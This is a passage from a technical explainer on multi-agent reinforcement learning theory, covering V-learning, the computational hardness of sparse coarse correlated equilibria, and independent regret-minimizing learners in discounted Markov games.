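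If the players do not know the game, the number of observations they need is also a barrier, however much computing power they have. With m players, any method needs exponentially many queries in m to produce a sparse CCE with an error of order 1/m, unless the mixture contains exponentially many policies. By contrast, a bandit learner's external regret in a one-shot game does not depend on the number of players.

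### How V-learning avoids the barrier

During training, V-learning's players follow product Markov policies and use little computation. The hardness result therefore implies that the sequence of policies they play cannot give every player low regret in all games, unless PPAD-hard problems have efficient algorithms. V-learning's guarantee relies on a weaker condition, low regret at each state.

Suppose in one late state, action L earns 1 and R earns 0 during the first half of training, and then the payoffs switch. A learner that always plays each with probability 1/2 has no external regret in this state. But the other players' early moves may allow a deviating policy to reach the state only during the first half. This policy can play L there and earn 1 per visit, while the learner averages 1/2. Low regret at a state therefore doesn't guarantee low regret against a policy that reaches it at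 different times.

V-learning deals with this after training, when it builds the equilibrium by drawing a new visit at every step. Foster and colleagues show that its output is a mixture of up to K^(KHS+1) product policies for K training episodes. With 1.25 million episodes, 10 states and 5 steps, this bound has about 380 million digits. The output is therefore far from sparse, so the theorem does not apply to it.

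A shared seed also allows low regret during play. The players can train for the first K of T episodes and play V-learning's output for the rest. Training adds regret of order K, and the remaining episodes add about T/√K because the output's error falls like 1/√K. Both are of order T^(2/3) when K = T^(2/3), so the average regret goes to zero. Foster and colleagues conclude that with a shared seed, learning with low regret is hardly different from computing an equilibrium, so the hardness comes from requiring independent play.

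### Slow early steps and fast late ones

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies learners that share no seed and do not see one another's policies or payoffs. Its algorithm gives every player low regret against all history-dependent policies, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Each player runs an optimistic learner in every state, as in the full-information methods described earlier, but with a learning rate that depends on the step. With H = 5 and T episodes, the rates are proportional to T^(−13/16) at the first step, then T^(−10/16), T^(−7/16), T^(−4/16) and finally T^(−1/16). With a million episodes, the last step's rate is more than 30,000 times the first's. Play at early steps changes slowly, so the chance that a deviating policy reaches a given late state also changes slowly. Learners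 at late steps adapt quickly, so in the example with L and R they would switch soon after the payoffs do.

The average regret over T episodes of H steps falls like T^(−3/(3H+1)). With 5 steps, halving it takes about 40 times as many episodes, and with 10 steps about 1,300 times as many. For two players, 5 steps, 10 actions and ε = 0.5, the theorem's explicit constants require about 4 × 10^22 episodes, even with the best choice of base learning rate. This version also assumes the full-information setting. A second version estimates each action's average payoff from play, but it requires every state to be reached with at least a minimum probability whenever all players explore a little.

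Discounting helps because the learners can ignore distant steps. The number of steps they need grows only like log(1/ε), so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, meaning 1/ε raised to a power that itself grows like log(1/ε). For ε = 0.1, the theorem uses 6 steps when γ = 1/2 and 51 when γ = 0.9. With 51 steps, each halving of the regret over those steps multiplies the number of episodes by more than 2^51.

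Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that a sparse CCE is hard to find even when the mixture can contain polynomially many policies, assuming that the basic PPAD problem takes exponential time. For every fixed rational discount factor and every polynomial limit on the number of policies, there is an accuracy of one over some power of the game's size at which no polynomial-time algorithm finds a sparse CCE. The proof runs the repeated game from Foster and colleagues' result for about log n steps, where n is the number of actions, and then moves to a state that never changes. Because discounting shrinks gains at the last of these steps only by a power of n, a sufficiently accurate equilibrium still yields a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

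The paper's conclusion extends this to CCEs in general, but the theorem covers only mixtures of polynomially many product policies. For a fixed number of players, a program given the game can cut it off after enough steps and use backward induction to find a step-dependent Markov CCE in polynomial time.
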